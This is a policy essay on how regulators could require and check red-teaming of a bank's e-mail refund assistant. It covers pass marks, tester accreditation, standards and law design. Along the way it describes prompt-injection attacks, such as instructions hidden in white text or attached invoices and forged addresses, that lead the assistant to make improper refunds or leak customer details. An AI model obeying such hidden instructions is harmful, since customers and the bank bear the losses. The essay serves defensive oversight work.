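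| Records | The bank keeps the version and settings of the assistant, the testers' names and hours, every attempt and reply, the way of judging success, and every repair. It registers each exercise with the supervisor before it begins and sends the results afterwards, including those of exercises it stopped early. |

Replying only to the address on file stops a stranger from receiving a customer's details, but it creates a new problem. A stranger who forges the customer's address could make the assistant send that customer a fraudulent link from the bank's mailbox. The restriction on links is meant to prevent this.

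The daily cap would also inconvenience honest customers, because it allows only 20 refunds of 50 euros each. On the morning after a billing error, thousands of them would have to wait for an employee. The bank could raise the cap for a day if an employee approves it, but shouldn't let the assistant raise it.

The pass mark is different for money and personal details. If 3 of 3,000 independent attempts at an improper refund succeed, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.26%. With 200 hostile e-mails a day, that means at most about one improper refund every two days, or about 9,400 euros a year. A bank could reasonably accept this if the assistant saves it much more. Savings can't justify leaking other people's account details, because the customers would bear the harm.

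The attempts won't be fully independent, which is why the draft requires 300 ideas. If the automated attacker tries ten versions of each idea and the results within an idea have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 attempts provide as much evidence as about 1,600 independent ones. A clean result would then support a bound of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. With the same correlation, 3,000 versions of a single idea would provide only as much evidence as about ten independent attempts.

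At the invented prices used earlier, the two teams of one tester each would cost 30,000 euros, and the 9,000 automated attempts would cost 450 euros. The bank would also have to pay its own staff to build the copies and read the results. A small savings bank that receives five hostile e-mails a day might find this excessive. If it buys a standard assistant, the supplier could commission the main exercise once for all its customers, and each bank would test only its own settings and connections.

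Buckley (2026), of the technology trade association techUK, similarly writes in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that most organisations providing the UK's essential services buy AI rather than build it, and that reusable evidence would save buyers and suppliers money. The purchase is also the buyer's best chance to demand access for testers and advance notice of a new model. Without that notice, the bank can't carry out its retests.

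A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, already divides the work this way. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, it requires security testing before an AI system's release and expects the operator to test again before deployment. It also encourages using independent testers. HackerOne sells such tests, so it benefits from a strict reading of the standard, but the division makes sense because the supplier can repair the model and the bank knows what it has connected to the model.

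The draft would stop the shortcuts that the vague rule in the opening example allowed. The bank couldn't comply by running two hundred stored prompts or by attacking the model without its inbox. It would have to retest after changing the model or raising the refund ceiling. It could still hire weak testers, but they would have to find the planted weakness. The supervisor has to choose that weakness, because otherwise the bank could plant one that anyone would find.

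Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes a performance if nobody follows up on the findings, and they recommend checking that each repair doesn't create a new problem. The "ordinary work" test does part of this checking. If the bank repairs a weakness by making the assistant treat anyone who writes unusual English as suspicious, the error rate for second-language writers will rise.

### How can a supervisor check the result?

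The bank could mistakenly give the automated attacker a copy of the system with no working connection to the payments system. Every attempt at an improper refund would then fail, and the bank would accurately report 3,000 attempts and no successes.

| Way of checking | Would it reveal the mistake? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | No | The bank believes its own result |
| Document review | Yes, if the reviewer notices that honest customers got no refunds either | The reviewer sees only what the bank recorded |
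| Accredited testers | Probably, once they try an ordinary refund | The bank chooses and pays them |
| Repeated tests by the regulator | Yes, if it tests the assistant that customers use | The regulator needs staff and access |
| Incident reports set against test results | Yes, but only after launch | Many breaches go unnoticed |

Self-declaration is enough for the handbook search tool, where a mistake costs little. For the refund assistant it should only be the start.

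Document review can be quite effective if the reviewer chooses which records to read. If the bank scored 5% of the attempts wrongly, a reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Reading 60 records might take a day. The reviewer should choose them after the bank has submitted all its records.

Repeating tests is a stronger check because the regulator doesn't have to trust the bank's records. The regulator could rerun a sample of the bank's attacks and add some that worked at other banks. At the invented price of 5 cents an attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost 50 euros, so most of the expense would be staff.

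The regulator also needs a legal right to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it can't compel them to share models. They write that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A bank supervisor has more power over a bank than AISI has over an American developer, but it could face the same problem with the foreign company that supplies the bank's model.

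The bank can use incident reports to check its earlier tests. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were clean and independent, so the bank expects a success rate below 0.1%. In 90 days the assistant receives 18,000 hostile e-mails, which should lead to at most about 18 breaches. If the bank confirms 60, attackers are succeeding more than three times as often as the upper bound. Either the testers were too weak or attackers have found a new method.

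A low number of incidents is much less informative, because someone who tricks the assistant into an improper refund won't complain. The bank therefore has to look for breaches itself, for example by having staff review 100 random refunds a week. Buckley recommends extending existing incident-reporting systems to AI rather than creating new ones. That would work well for a leak of customer data, but an improper 50-euro refund would probably be too small to report, so the bank should also send the supervisor its breach totals.

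Insurers may also be good checkers, since they lose money if they accept a bad test. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), insurers already consider companies' assurance practices when they decide what to cover, and investors ask for evidence of these practices before they buy.

### Who checks the testers?

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers companies that assess other companies' AI. "Assurance" here means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. More than 524 companies were working in the UK market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but DSIT wrote that the quality of what they sold was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that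 could cause harm.

DSIT compared three ways to raise quality:

| What someone would approve | Main advantage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, through certificates or a professional register | Customers can see who has the right skills | Nobody has agreed what the skills are |
| Processes, such as a method for bias audits | Different firms' work becomes more consistent | Approval is slow and expensive, and can freeze a method that should change |
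| Firms, through accreditation | Customers get a mark of competence and impartiality | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

DSIT preferred to start with people, and thought the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two. It also thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. That order seems right for red-teaming. DSIT notes that certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average. If approving a list of attacks on AI agents took that long, the list would be out of date by the time it was approved.

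Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession, as BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the members include the national bodies for standards, measurement and accreditation. It has an initial one-year term to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need, and map the information they need from clients. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism with its own certificate. By the end of November, Buckley reported that delivery of the roadmap was well under way, but the consortium is still doing the preparatory work for certificates, so a bank can't yet rely on one when it hires a red team.

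Accreditation is further along, but it covers how companies manage AI rather than how they test it. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been running a pilot for organisations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to finishing and twelve more had applications in progress. UKAS checks the certification body, which checks how a company manages its AI. Neither check requires anyone to test the refund assistant with a hostile e-mail, so the bank could earn a certificate from an accredited body and still lose money to instructions hidden in white text.

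Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure and similar uses, and that UKAS then certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its current remit. DSIT's objection that there are too few standards would probably also apply.

A practical exam might get around part of that objection. An accreditation body could build twenty versions of an e-mail assistant, plant serious weaknesses in ten of them, and see which ones each firm can breach. A firm that breached nine of the ten weak versions and one of the ten sound ones would have shown skill. Its customers could also judge how much it means when the firm fails to breach their own system, which they can't judge from a certificate based on training courses. The body would need to change the weaknesses regularly, or firms would learn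 them. Twenty versions would also give only a rough estimate of how often a firm breaches weak systems and how often it breaches sound ones.

Some assessments need more than skill at attacking systems. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors also have to judge a system's wider effects on society, and that firms mostly train them in-house because courses are expensive or impractical. Testing the refund assistant requires someone who can hijack an agent and someone, not necessarily the same person, who can tell whether a customer got a fair answer.

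Testers need access as well as skill. DSIT's list of what assessors may need ranges from documents about how a company manages the system to the model's training data and inner workings. The refund assistant's testers need only its instructions, tools and logs, and a working copy of it. Asking for less should make the bank and its supplier more willing to cooperate, since DSIT found that companies worry about confidentiality and that sharing too much may expose them to security risks. For more sensitive material, DSIT points to a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which evaluators work inside a secure computing environment.

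Independence is the hardest part to fix, because the bank pays the testers and can hire someone else next time. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, who welcomes the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics. She says existing assurance standards can apply to AI, but that people still debate whether they are sufficient. Accounting has long had the same problem, because clients pay their own auditors, and professional rules have reduced it without removing it. Registering each exercise in advance would help by preventing the bank from hiding a bad result. For the most important systems, the supervisor could choose the testers and charge the bank.

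### Are the international standards ready?

A law could refer to an international standard instead of describing red-teaming itself, but the standard on red-teaming isn't ready. ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards on AI testing, and only some parts are far along.

ISO/IEC published Part 2, an overview of AI testing, in November 2025. Part 3 covers verification and validation. ISO/IEC sent a near-final draft of it back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a second one in February 2026. Part 7, on red-teaming, was registered as a new project in April 2025. Its proposed scope includes how to plan an exercise, identify ways to attack, and document the findings. ISO/IEC lists Part 8, on systems that generate text in response to prompts, as a working group draft. That draft also covers red-teaming and builds on Part 7.

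IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* reports that Singapore proposed Part 8 and that such standards usually go through several years of review and ballots. A regulator that waits for Parts 7 and 8 could therefore wait a long time. It could already use Part 2 to ask an operator why it chose its tests.

Less formal guidance is available sooner than standards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union had completed its first guidance on best practice. In the United States, NIST took comments on its TEVV-Athlon draft until 6 October. A regulator could borrow from such guidance to write its own instructions and replace them when the standards are ready.

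### Should the law name methods or outcomes?

A law could require a method, such as red-teaming the assistant, or it could require only an outcome, such as that the assistant must not reveal customers' details, and let the bank decide how to achieve it.

Naming outcomes works well when failures are visible and the operator pays for them. If the assistant makes too many improper refunds, the bank loses its own money and will notice when it checks its accounts, so a regulator doesn't need to tell it how many tests to run. The bank may also find a better way to prevent the problem than the regulator would have.

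Leaked details are different, because customers suffer the harm and may never learn where the criminals got their information. A bank could break the rule for years without anyone knowing. The same is true of a hiring program that rejects good applicants or a screening tool that misses cancers. In these cases the regulator needs evidence before launch, so the law has to address how to get it.

But methods written into a law are hard to change. New York's calculation still leaves out age and disability, and the city would have to change its rules to add them. If a 2023 law had required companies to try a fixed set of attack prompts, they would now be running tests that most new models pass easily.

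The middle course is a binding duty to test, with a list of methods that a regulator can update. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call documents of this kind "intermediate instruments". They have to be specific enough for agencies to follow and for someone to check, but general enough for very different uses. OMB's memoranda have to work for a program that detects invasive bullfrogs as well as one that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. Friedler worked on the Biden administration's version, so she isn't a neutral judge of it, but the Trump administration kept much of its structure.

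OMB's memorandum is an incomplete example, though, because it requires testing but lets agencies choose almost any test. A better list would match methods to uses, as the table of six uses tries to do. Buckley likewise asks for clearer expectations by sector and use case, and wants existing sector regulators to handle AI in essential services. Bank and hospital regulators know which payments failures and missed diagnoses are serious.

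The strongest objection to an updatable list is that a government can quickly remove a protection that exists only in the list, without asking the legislature. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Trump administration's memorandum, which dropped election infrastructure and many education systems from the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

The law should therefore contain the parts that need to last. For systems like the refund assistant, these are the duty to test before launch and after major changes, the duty to hand over the records, and the regulator's right to run its own tests and stop the system. The regulator's list can require red-teaming for any AI agent that reads outsiders' messages and can pay money or open customers' accounts. The list should also set the number of attempts, because a better automated attacker could make 3,000 far too few within a year.

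The regulator should review the list at least once a year and publish its reasons for removing anything. It should also state that following the list doesn't excuse an operator from testing for other dangers it knows about. If the bank's staff hear that criminals are hiding instructions in attached invoices, they should test the assistant against that trick straight away, even if it isn't on the list.
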